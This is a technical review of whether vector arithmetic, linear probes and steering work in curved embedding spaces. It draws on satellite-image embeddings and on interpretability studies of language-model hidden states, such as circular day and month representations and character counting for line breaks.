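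The search for the embedding nearest to the sum may also have returned the place the arithmetic started from, as often happens with word analogies. Rahman and colleagues do not mention excluding that place, and their shifts were short. If a neighbourhood spreads about equally in ten directions, a typical neighbour is √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations from the centre. A shift of one standard deviation from the centre therefore ends much closer to its starting point than to most neighbours. If the search returned the same place, perhaps in a different year, it would show almost no change even if the direction of the shift was right.

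### Accurate probes with different directions

The arithmetic might have failed because a single principal component is a crude stand-in for rainfall or temperature. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which can combine all 64 numbers. They fitted one set to the whole country, one to each of five regions, and one to the 100 nearest neighbours of each of the 500 starting places.

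The probes were accurate, so the embeddings clearly contain the information. The countrywide probes explained between 84% of the variance (for rainfall) and 98% (for elevation). The local rainfall probes explained a median of 93%, though Rahman and colleagues note that rainfall varies little over 25 to 50 km in most of the country, which makes the task easier.

The directions were much less consistent. The next table compares each local probe's direction with that of the countrywide probe for the same property. Unrelated directions in 64 dimensions would have an average cosine of 0.10, or an angle of about 84°.

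| Property | Cosine between local and global directions | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.14 | 82° |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| Vegetation index | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |

Even for elevation, the most stable of the four, the local and countrywide directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. For rainfall, the countrywide direction is almost no help in predicting the local one.

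Rahman and colleagues then repeated the targeted shift with the probe directions. A shift of one standard deviation changed the intended property by only 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for the local principal components, even though the probes were the more accurate predictors. The researchers attribute this to curvature, which means that a direction that explains the differences among 100 neighbours fails even one step beyond them.

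However, the comparison favours the principal components for simpler reasons that don't require a curved space. Each step is one standard deviation of the neighbours along the chosen direction, and the leading principal components are the directions of greatest spread, so a step along a probe direction is usually shorter. A probe's weights also needn't point the way the embeddings move when the property changes, as Park and colleagues showed for language models.

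The size of the changes is also hard to judge, because Rahman and colleagues don't report the change a perfect shift would have produced. If rainfall varies little within a neighbourhood, a step the size of the local spread can change it by only a small fraction of its range across the country. A change of 0.073 standard deviations may therefore be a poor result or a fairly good one.

### Rotation without curvature

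Rahman and colleagues offer another possible interpretation, that the directions rotate because surface processes vary from region to region and a probe trained on a small neighbourhood picks up whatever varies together there. On the Great Plains, for example, rainfall increases towards the east as the land gets lower, while on the western slopes of the Sierra Nevada it increases as the land gets higher. A local rainfall probe might therefore give elevation a negative weight on the Plains and a positive one in the Sierra, even if the embeddings were perfectly flat. On this view, local probes are unsuitable for arithmetic across a continent. Rahman and colleagues do not choose between the two interpretations, and they add that other models, probes or ways of testing a shift might give different results.

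Some properties do have stable directions in AlphaEarth. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) analysed AlphaEarth and a similar product, Tessera, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a much larger learned set. Young and Keshav looked for features that became active on burned land after a fire but not before it, and did the same for forest clearing and other events. They then tested whether the features gave the right date for events they had not used to select them. These are the results for AlphaEarth, with random sets of features for comparison.

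| Event | Correctly dated | Random features (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in Canada's boreal forest | 94% | 20% |
| Forest clearing in the Amazon | 92% | 32% |
| Fires in south-east Australia | 62% | 37% |

A fixed set of directions can therefore identify burned or cleared land across a large region. Features for winter wheat on the American Plains identified wheat equally well in Europe, with an AUC of 0.80 in both places, even though the embeddings of European wheat fields are closer to those of other European cropland than to those of American wheat.

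Whether land has burned is close to a yes/no attribute, while rainfall is continuous. The contrast fits the pattern in word embeddings, where yes/no attributes tend to have constant offsets and continuous ones do not. It is only suggestive, because the two studies used different methods. Young and Keshav trained a separate set of features for each region and tested whether the features could identify a condition, not whether adding one to the embedding of an unburned forest would produce that of a burned one. As the helix shows, a direction that identifies a condition may still fail as an offset.

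### Searching instead of adding

A nearest-neighbour search worked much better than arithmetic. For each of 10,000 places, Rahman and colleagues looked up the 10 nearest embeddings and measured how much each environmental variable differed among them, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If ten places average 800 mm of rain a year with a standard deviation of 120 mm, the coefficient is 0.15. They averaged the coefficients over the variables, so a low score means that places with similar embeddings also have similar environments.

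The average was 0.144 on the Great Plains, the most consistent region, and 0.218 in the Pacific Northwest, the least consistent, where rainfall and vegetation change quickly over short distances. Some matches may have been easy to find. The data set has seven annual embeddings for each place, so a place's nearest neighbours may include the same place in other years, or an adjacent point.

It makes sense that search still works where arithmetic fails, whatever the cause of the rotation. Search uses only the distances between nearby embeddings, so it doesn't have to apply a direction from one region in another. Curvature also distorts short distances much less than it rotates directions.

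Rahman and colleagues tried to predict where the search would do well. A linear model with five geometric measurements, including the local dimension and the tangent angle, explained 32% of the variation in the scores. The best single predictor was the average distance to the neighbours, with a correlation of 0.48. The search is less reliable where similar places are scarce, which would also be true in a flat space. They also built a language-model agent around this kind of search. A second model rated the agent's answers to environmental questions at 3.79 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for answers without any data.

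A search can also replace some uses of the arithmetic. To find a wetter counterpart of a valley, a user can restrict the database to places with more rain and take the one whose embedding is closest to the valley's. This requires rainfall records but no direction for "wetter".

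## Does a rotating probe direction show that the space is curved?

A rotating probe direction is weak evidence of curvature, because several other causes can produce it in a flat space. In the satellite study, the rainfall probe for a typical neighbourhood of 100 places pointed about 82° away from the probe for the whole country. Rahman and colleagues call this "independent confirmation" of the curvature they had inferred from tangent spaces, although they acknowledge that local probes may only reflect regional differences. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how much rotation each cause could produce.

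### How much the sphere contributes

AlphaEarth embeddings all have length 1, so some curvature is certain. Take two embeddings, p and q, at right angles to each other, and a direction v of length 1 that runs along the sphere at p. Parallel transport from p to q turns only the part of v that points towards q. If that part has length a, the cosine between v before and after the journey is

1 − a²

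The sphere has 63 dimensions, so a random direction has an average a² of 1/63. This gives a cosine of 0.98, or a turn of 10°. If the embeddings vary in only about 13 dimensions, the turn is about 23°.

The sphere's curvature therefore explains little of an 82° gap, unless the rainfall direction at one place points towards the other. Either the embeddings bend much more sharply within the sphere, or the gap has another cause.

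### Fitting 64 weights to 100 places

A probe with 64 weights can fit chance patterns in 100 places. If the rainfall figures were pure noise, ordinary regression would explain about 65% (64/99) of their variance in the places used for the fit. The usual safeguard is to test the probe on places left out of the fit. Rahman and colleagues report a median of 93% for the local rainfall probes but don't mention leaving any places out. The standard correction for the number of weights lowers 93% to about 80%, so the probes probably contain real information about rainfall.

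But a probe can predict well and still have a badly estimated direction. Suppose the space is flat, and one fixed direction explains 80% of the variance in rainfall everywhere. Within each neighbourhood, the embeddings vary strongly in ten dimensions, including the rainfall direction, and only a tenth as much in the other 54. The weights on the weak dimensions hardly affect the predictions, so the regression estimates them poorly. If the noise in rainfall has a variance of 1, the true weights have a squared length of 4, and the expected squared error is

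(10/1 + 54/0.01) / (100 − 64 − 2) = 159

In this flat example, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about √(4/163), or 0.16, and the apparent accuracy would be 93%. These figures are very close to the 0.14 and 93% in the satellite study.

The uneven spread across dimensions causes most of the drop in cosine. If all 64 dimensions varied equally, the cosine would be about 0.82. Real neighbourhoods are uneven too, with an average participation ratio of 10.0 in the satellite study. However, Rahman and colleagues used ridge regression, which reduces this kind of error by penalising large weights. The example shows only that noise could produce the whole gap.

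### Penalties and correlations

The ridge penalty can rotate a direction even without noise. For uncorrelated dimensions, it multiplies each weight by

S / (S + α)

where S is the sum of the neighbours' squared deviations along that dimension, and α is the strength of the penalty, which Rahman and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) everywhere, and each of two regions has 100 neighbours.

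| Region | Standard deviations | S | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.3 and 0.05 | 9 and 0.25 | (0.9, 0.2) |
| East | 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 9 | (0.2, 0.9) |

The fitted directions are 65° apart, although the space is flat and the true direction never changes. Rahman and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the embeddings before fitting. Scaling each embedding coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 would make the penalty distort the weights less, but it would also leave them more sensitive to noise.

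Correlations between properties can also rotate a probe, as with rainfall and elevation on the Great Plains and in the Sierra Nevada. Park and colleagues describe a similar effect in language models. If French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French may put some weight on gender, because gender helps predict the language.

### Reading a property and changing it

Even a perfectly estimated probe may not point the way the embeddings move when the property changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the interference. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). But a change in the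 signal affects only the first channel, so the recording moves along (1, 0), 45° from the weights.

Haufe and colleagues call the direction of movement the activation pattern. They recover it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the channels vary and how they vary together. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), so the pattern is

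(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0)

This pattern correctly points along the first channel. If another region had the same pattern but noise with the opposite correlation, its best weights would be proportional to (1, −2). The two probes would be 127° apart, even though the property moves the data in the same direction in both regions.

Brain researchers still use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings because the raw weights partly cancel noise.

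The correction would be easy to apply to satellite embeddings. In ordinary regression, the pattern is the covariance between each of the 64 numbers and the property, so it doesn't require estimating 64 weights at once. In the flat example with ten strong dimensions, a pattern estimated from 100 places would have a cosine of about 0.94 to the true one, compared with 0.16 for the weights. Comparing patterns would be a much better test of rotation, and moving along them would be a fairer test of the arithmetic. A pattern still includes whatever else changes with rainfall in that region, so patterns can also differ between regions even when the space is flat.

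Park and colleagues make a related conversion for language models. They measure directions with a "causal inner product", which puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as gender and language. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two offsets u and v with

uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. An offset between output vectors works as a probe on hidden states, and multiplying it by C⁻¹ turns it into a steering vector. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions allow many such inner products and that they have no principle for choosing one.

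The choice matters because rescaling individual coordinates of the embeddings changes the angles between probes as well as their weights. For example, tripling the second number in every embedding reduces the angle between probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 90° to 37°. AlphaEarth's coordinates are less arbitrary than a language model's because its training directly controls the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them.

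### A nonlinear property in a flat space

Suppose the embedding is a flat map with coordinates for warmth and moisture, each running from 1 to 3, and plant growth equals warmth times moisture. In a cold, wet place at (1, 3), growth increases fastest in the direction (3, 1), mostly towards more warmth. In a hot, dry place at (3, 1), it increases fastest in the direction (1, 3), mostly towards more moisture. The two directions are 53° apart.

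A single linear probe would still explain 96% of the variance in growth if places were spread evenly over the map. So a probe can be highly accurate across a whole country even when there are large local differences in direction. More data wouldn't remove these differences, because they come from the property itself.

### Nearly tied components

Rahman and colleagues also found that the first principal component of a neighbourhood rarely matched that of the country. This comparison doesn't involve a probe, but it has its own source of instability. When two components have nearly the same variance, a small change in the sample can swap or mix them. With 100 points, the typical error in the direction of the first component, in radians, is about

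√(λ₁λ₂/100) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. For variances of 2 and 1, the error is 8°. For variances of 1.1 and 1, the formula gives 60°, which is too large for the approximation to hold but means that the direction is almost arbitrary.

In a flat space with 22 equally variable dimensions, arbitrary first components would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.17 with any fixed direction. The satellite study measured 0.169.

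The same instability affects tangent spaces, which researchers usually estimate from the leading local components. Two ten-dimensional spaces have ten angles between them, and Rahman and colleagues don't say which one they measured. If they used the largest, one badly estimated direction could account for the result. Suppose two tangent spaces share nine directions, and noise makes the tenth random within the remaining 55 dimensions. The largest angle will typically be about 84°, so angles above 60° in most places would be unsurprising.

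Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, found this problem in the language model BERT. When they increased the neighbourhood from 25 to 200 points, the number of dimensions estimated by local principal component analysis rose from 17 to 69. On an artificial doughnut-shaped surface, the same method correctly gave 2 every time. They also estimated BERT's tangent spaces in two different ways and got results nearly at right angles to each other. With such data, a large angle between two estimated tangent spaces may be due more to how they were estimated than to the embeddings.

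### Steps too short to reach another place

The targeted shifts may have failed even where they pointed in the right direction, because the search can return the place where the shift started. A simple model shows how likely this is.

Suppose 100 neighbours evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius R around the starting place. Their standard deviation in any direction is R/√12. After a step of length t, another place can be nearer than the start only if it lies within t of the new point. The expected number of such places is

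100 × (t/R)¹⁰

For a step of one standard deviation, this is 0.0004, so the search almost always returns the start. For two standard deviations, it is 0.41, and the search returns the start about two-thirds of the time. Shortening a step by 20% removes 89% of the places that could replace the start, which may be why the shorter steps along probe directions had so little effect.

Real neighbourhoods are less even, and steps along their leading components are longer than this average. Rahman and colleagues measured some change, so their search must sometimes have returned a place other than the starting one. Excluding the starting place would help, but the search might then often return that place's nearest neighbour, just as word analogies often return the nearest neighbour of c. Running the same search without any shift would be a useful control.

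### What counts as chance

The satellite study's average alignment, ignoring signs, is 0.169, and the matching chance level is 0.100. The published chance level of 0.125 is the root mean square, 1/√64, which is larger than the average.

Even the correct figure assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is false for these embeddings. The country's first component accounts for 17.6% of the variance, so the difference between two randomly chosen places would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.33 with it. The local components are less aligned with the national one than this chance level. A flat space could produce this result, because a place's nearest neighbours are similar by definition and may differ least along the axis that separates the country's regions.

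A better baseline for probes comes from shuffling the rainfall figures within each neighbourhood and fitting the probes again. The sign of the agreement between local and national probes also matters. Rahman and colleagues ignored it when they plotted that agreement for rainfall, so a local probe slightly opposed to the national one would count as slightly aligned with it.

Their argument from dimensions has a similar weakness. They say that the ratio of the local dimension to the participation ratio, 0.78 in their data, would be near 1 on a flat manifold. But a complete sphere in 64 dimensions, which is curved everywhere, has a local dimension of 63 and a participation ratio of 64, so its ratio is 0.98. A flat sheet with variances of 3 and 1 has a local dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.6, so its ratio is 1.25. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish flat shapes from curved ones.

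Estimates of local dimension also tend to be too low. Hai and Li tested a version of the same estimator on artificial data and found that it underestimated the dimension of flat 25-dimensional data by up to about 40%. An underestimate of 22% would be enough to explain the satellite result.

### Better tests

A simple first step is to fit two probes in the same neighbourhood on separate sets of places. If each probe has a cosine of r with the true local direction, their cosine with each other will be about r². Dividing the observed cosine between the local and national probes by r then corrects for noise in the local probe. The national probe has almost no noise.

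| Agreement within a neighbourhood | r | Corrected cosine, if 0.14 was observed | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 81° |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 46° |

The same observation can therefore come from a large rotation or a moderate one. Each set needs well over 64 places, and each block of land should go entirely into one set, because adjacent places have similar weather.

Hai and Li show how much using separate samples can change an estimate. They used 300 examples to estimate the separation in 768 dimensions between two groups whose true separation was zero. The usual method gave 3.24 standard deviations, which would imply an almost perfect AUC of 0.99. When they estimated the difference between the groups separately in each half of the data and combined the two estimates, the result fell to 0.50.

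Another test is to repeat the analysis on artificial data from a flat space. For AlphaEarth, researchers would generate random vectors with the same covariance as the real embeddings, use one fixed direction to assign rainfall, and add a realistic amount of noise. They would also scale the vectors to length 1, which adds the mild curvature of the sphere. If local directions disagree as much in the artificial data as in the real data, further curvature isn't needed to explain the disagreement. If they disagree less, noise is probably not the whole cause, but the rest could still come from regional differences in covariance, which can rotate a probe and which the artificial data lack.

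The change with distance helps to separate the remaining causes.

| Cause | Two probes in one neighbourhood | Change between neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disagree | Equally poor agreement at all distances |
| Regional covariance | Agree | Follows the covariance, gradually or abruptly |
| Nonlinear property | Agree | Gradual, but tangent spaces stay the same |
| Curved manifold | Agree | Gradual, and tangent spaces turn too |

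The last two differ only in their tangent spaces, so those need careful measurement. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) notes that the accuracy of local principal components depends on the width of the neighbourhood and the number of points in it. A wide neighbourhood may contain much of the bend, while a narrow one is more affected by noise. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) measures curvature by how much the tangent space varies near a point, and distinguishes this naive value from the true curvature after allowing for noise.

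Suppose the points are scattered around a straight line. Halving the width of each neighbourhood also halves the number of points in it, and the error in the estimated slope becomes 2.8 times as large. If the neighbourhoods are also half as far apart, the apparent curvature becomes 5.7 times as large. On a smooth curve with little noise, the curvature estimate would settle at a fixed value as the neighbourhoods shrink. If it keeps growing instead, the apparent curvature may come from noise.

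Researchers can also measure the curvature directly by testing how far the neighbours depart from a flat tangent space as their distance from the centre grows. On a circle of radius R, the departure at a short distance r is about r²/(2R). Hai and Li tried this kind of fit on artificial shapes and found a median error of 17% in the curvature.

Distances offer a further check. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, use a standard formula that relates the straight-line distance t to the geodesic distance r:

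t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

Here κ is the squared extrinsic curvature in the direction of travel, which is 1/R² on a circle. The formula applies only when r is small compared with the reach. Over longer distances, researchers can approximate a geodesic by the shortest path through neighbouring data points. Such a path zigzags even in flat data. If the points form a square grid and the path can only follow the grid lines, the path between opposite corners is 1.41 times as long as the straight line. Researchers therefore can't tell much from the ratio unless they compare it with the ratio in flat data of similar density.

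### Do the embeddings form a manifold?

All these tests of curvature assume that the embeddings lie near a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the input embeddings of four language models. Input embeddings are the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

Their test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token. On a smooth manifold with d dimensions, doubling a short distance multiplies the count by about 2ᵈ, so a log-log plot of count against distance is roughly a straight line with slope d. A sudden change in slope is evidence that the tokens don't lie on a manifold without sharp bends. They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the distance grows but not to rise.

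| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the looser test (short and long distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 and 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 |

Only about 0.1% of the tokens in each model fail the manifold test. Since the threshold was a p-value of 0.001, about as many would fail by chance without a correction for multiple testing, or about 50 in GPT-2. The evidence therefore depends on the smallest p-values, which Robinson and colleagues report after making that correction. The smallest for GPT-2 is about 3 in 100 million, which is hard to attribute to chance.

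They also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token for the tokens to lie on a single manifold. In Mistral 7B, it was below 9 for a quarter of the tokens and above 220 for another quarter. Some of this variation may be estimation error, since Konior and colleagues found such measurements unstable in BERT.

A token may fail the test because the manifold bends very sharply near it, or because it lies at a singularity, such as a sharp point or a pinch, where no tangent space exists. The test can't distinguish between these cases. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some singularities. Tokens that failed the looser test include *affect* and *monitor*, each of which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues also warn that geodesic distances may be unstable near such tokens and may not correspond to differences in meaning.

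The satellite embeddings may not form a single manifold either. Their local dimension, estimated from 20 neighbours, has a standard deviation of 3.6 across places. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5, so some of the variation is probably real. If the embeddings form several pieces with different dimensions, a probe direction could change abruptly at a boundary even if every piece were flat.

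A method based on curved geometry can work well without showing that the space is curved. Konior and colleagues classified sentences by combining measurements of how a small neural network stretches the space around each token. On a test of grammatical acceptability, this method reached an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.731 for ordinary averaging. But an untrained network with random weights reached 0.760, so most of the gain didn't require the network to learn the shape of the data.

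Bernas and colleagues respond to Robinson's results with a weaker assumption, that a smooth manifold, or a few together, approximates the embeddings within each small neighbourhood. This is enough to define tangent spaces and curvature near most points. But it doesn't guarantee a smooth path between distant points. Parallel transport needs such a path to carry an offset from one point to the other.

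## What do the hidden states of language models show?

Researchers can change a language model's hidden states while it is running and see how the output changes. This lets them test whether the model uses a direction or curve they have found, which they can't do with word vectors or satellite embeddings. With these experiments, they have traced some failures of vector arithmetic to irrelevant information in the hidden states, and others to concepts that lie along curves.

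### Capitals after filtering

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeated the 2013 analogy test on Llama-2-7b, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. To get a vector for a word, they put it at the end of a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state of the last token. With these raw vectors, sums such as Athens − Greece + China led to the right capital 47% of the time.

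They then filtered the hidden states with weights from the model's own attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Each head has a value matrix V, which compresses an earlier token's hidden state, and an output matrix O, which turns the result into an addition to the current token's hidden state. The product OV keeps what the head would copy and discards the rest. Feucht and colleagues had already identified heads that copy a word's meaning and not its spelling, so they added up the matrices of the top 80:

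L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy on capitals to 80%. The model itself is about as accurate when it answers the same questions after seeing five examples.

The test is easier than the original because the search covers only the words in the task, which for common capitals means 46 candidates (23 countries and their capitals). But it is also harder, because the search can return the words in the question. Linzen found that word2vec almost never succeeded under that rule. Given the 60° limit for offsets of equal length, the filtered offsets for capitals must therefore point in fairly similar directions.

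Feucht and colleagues suggest that raw arithmetic suffers from interference, meaning that hidden states contain a lot of information irrelevant to the relation. Suppose the offset from *Greece* to *Athens* is (1, 1) and the offset from *China* to *Beijing* is (1, −1), where the second number reflects spelling. These offsets are at right angles but become identical once the filter removes the second number. The filter applies the same matrix L to every word, so it can't turn offsets by different amounts in different regions, as a correction for curvature usually would. Reducing L to its 256 strongest dimensions didn't lower the accuracy, so most of the 4,096 dimensions were unnecessary.

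A fixed filter can straighten some curves. For example, it can turn a helix into a line by removing the two coordinates that trace the coil. But countries and capitals don't form a continuum, so interference is the more likely explanation here.

A second filter, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either filter, but plural verbs worked only with the second. Results stayed poor on some apparently simple tasks, such as present participles, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question. Matching a word to its first letter also failed, because many words share a first letter and a single offset can't map them all to it.

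"Opposite" can't have a constant offset either, because the offset would have to equal its own negative. The 2013 list always puts the word with the negative prefix second, so adding the prefix could still have a constant offset, but that is a different relation from "opposite".

### Days and months

Opposites form a cycle of two, and the same argument applies to longer cycles. Twelve steps of one month lead back to the start, so the twelve offsets add up to zero. If they were all equal, each would have to be zero. This holds for any arrangement of the months, curved or not, and no filter can change it.

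Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They ran sparse autoencoders on these states, grouped the resulting features by direction, and checked that each circle was a single two-dimensional feature rather than two independent one-dimensional ones. They still call the circle "linear" in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane.

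To find out whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In the two larger models, researchers moved the hidden state of the named day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of that state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, so the circle carries the information about which day or month the question names. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't answer the questions, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

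Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B calculates "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not use rotation, which would be a natural method because a fixed rotation moves every month forward. They traced the sum to layer 18, at the last token of the question, and swapped that part of the hidden state between questions. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently, although both stand for September.

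The sums also lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The circle of months does not appear at the last token until a few layers later. Adding an offset or rotating the circle to move a month forward therefore differs from the model's own method.

The space between neighbouring days on the circle may also be empty. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's hidden state towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had a similar effect. Pushing a hidden state halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the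 model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same length at right angles to the ring, in the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the hidden state around the ring in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Near the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues had also worked in a late layer in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They found that a path along the ring passed through the days in order, while a straight path jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

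Whether the ring is continuous makes little difference to vector arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the ring, the one-day offset turns by 51° from each day to the next, so an offset taken from two days away has turned past the 60° limit. Gaps between the days matter more for methods that follow the ring, because these methods pass through hidden states that the model may never produce on its own.

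### Counting characters in a line

Text with a fixed line width shows why a curve can be useful to a model. To predict where a line will break, a model must track the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

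Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 in a line of text, and the averages formed a twisted curve that resembled a helix. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variation. The offset for "one more character" therefore changes direction along the line of text. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line. When the researchers swapped in the average for a different count within the six dimensions, the model changed its prediction about the line break, so the curve also affects the output.

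The model has a second curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads compare the count with the width by rotating one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head's attention depends on the dot product of the count and width vectors, which is therefore largest just before the line is full.

Here is a simplified version. Place a count of i at an angle of 2i° on a circle of radius 1 and a width of k at 2k°, and let the head rotate the count forward by 10°. The dot product is

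score = cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whatever the width. With 20 characters left, it is still 0.87, so a single circle gives a rather blurred signal. The ripples in the real curve help sharpen it. If each vector also had an equally large wave that turned four times as fast, the average score with 20 characters left would fall to 0.18, while the maximum would stay at 1.

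Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would work less well than a curve. First, if the character count i and the line width k are each represented by one number, their dot product is a multiple of i × k. When five characters remain, i × k is 45 × 50 = 2,250 for a 50-character line of text and 95 × 100 = 9,500 for a 100-character one, so no single threshold works. This reason isn't decisive, because adding a constant second coordinate would let the head compute i − k. Second, the model would need some very long vectors to keep 150 values far enough apart on a straight line, whereas a curve can keep them apart with vectors of similar lengths.

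One of the heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one rotation isn't enough. Several heads with different rotations together cover the whole range.

The representation is much flatter in the last step. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can then separate hidden states where the word fits from those where it doesn't, and such a boundary predicted the real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. The same model therefore uses strongly curved and nearly flat arrangements for different steps of one task. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the final counts cover a much smaller range, so they need less room.

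### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a straight steering vector can fail when representations lie along a curve. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that produced the list, so the researchers could read off the mean and standard deviation the model had inferred.

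For lists with means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, all with a spread of 100, the hidden states formed a smooth curve. For lists with a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200, they formed another.

In the steering test, Sarfati and colleagues started from last-layer hidden states for a mean of 300 and aimed for a mean of 500. To follow a straight path, they added part of the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the spread became much larger than 100. When they instead followed a smooth curve through the average states for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

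A straight path wouldn't always cause this problem. A language model's scores are roughly the logarithms of its probabilities, and the last layer computes them from the hidden state with a linear map, apart from a rescaling step. The point halfway along a straight path therefore averages the two sets of log-probabilities. For exact normal distributions with a spread of 100, this gives

½ log P₃₀₀(x) + ½ log P₇₀₀(x) = constant − (x − 500)² / (2 × 100²)

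which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100. The distortion must come from some departure from this ideal. One possibility is that the model's probabilities level off far from the mean, where a true bell curve keeps falling. Averaging two such distributions would leave too much probability near 300 and 700, and so widen the spread. The curved path avoids the problem because it passes through states that the model produces for real lists.

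The model itself doesn't always follow that curve. When the mean of a list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean caught up quickly, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to recover. A wider spread is reasonable when the evidence has just changed, but it is an error when steering was meant to change only the mean.

### Probes that turn with the mean

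Sarfati and colleagues also trained a set of linear probes, one for each mean from 300 to 700, which they call a linear field probe. On hidden states not used in training, the probes picked the right mean 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last. Probes for neighbouring means had similar directions, and the similarity fell smoothly as the means moved apart. A separate probe, trained to tell 300 from 350, became less accurate on pairs further along the curve.

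This is the clearest case so far of probe directions that change from place to place in a language model's representation space. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the correct mean for every list. Regional differences in climate or terrain could not distort the probe results, as they might have in the satellite study. The smooth change between neighbouring probes is also hard to explain by noise.

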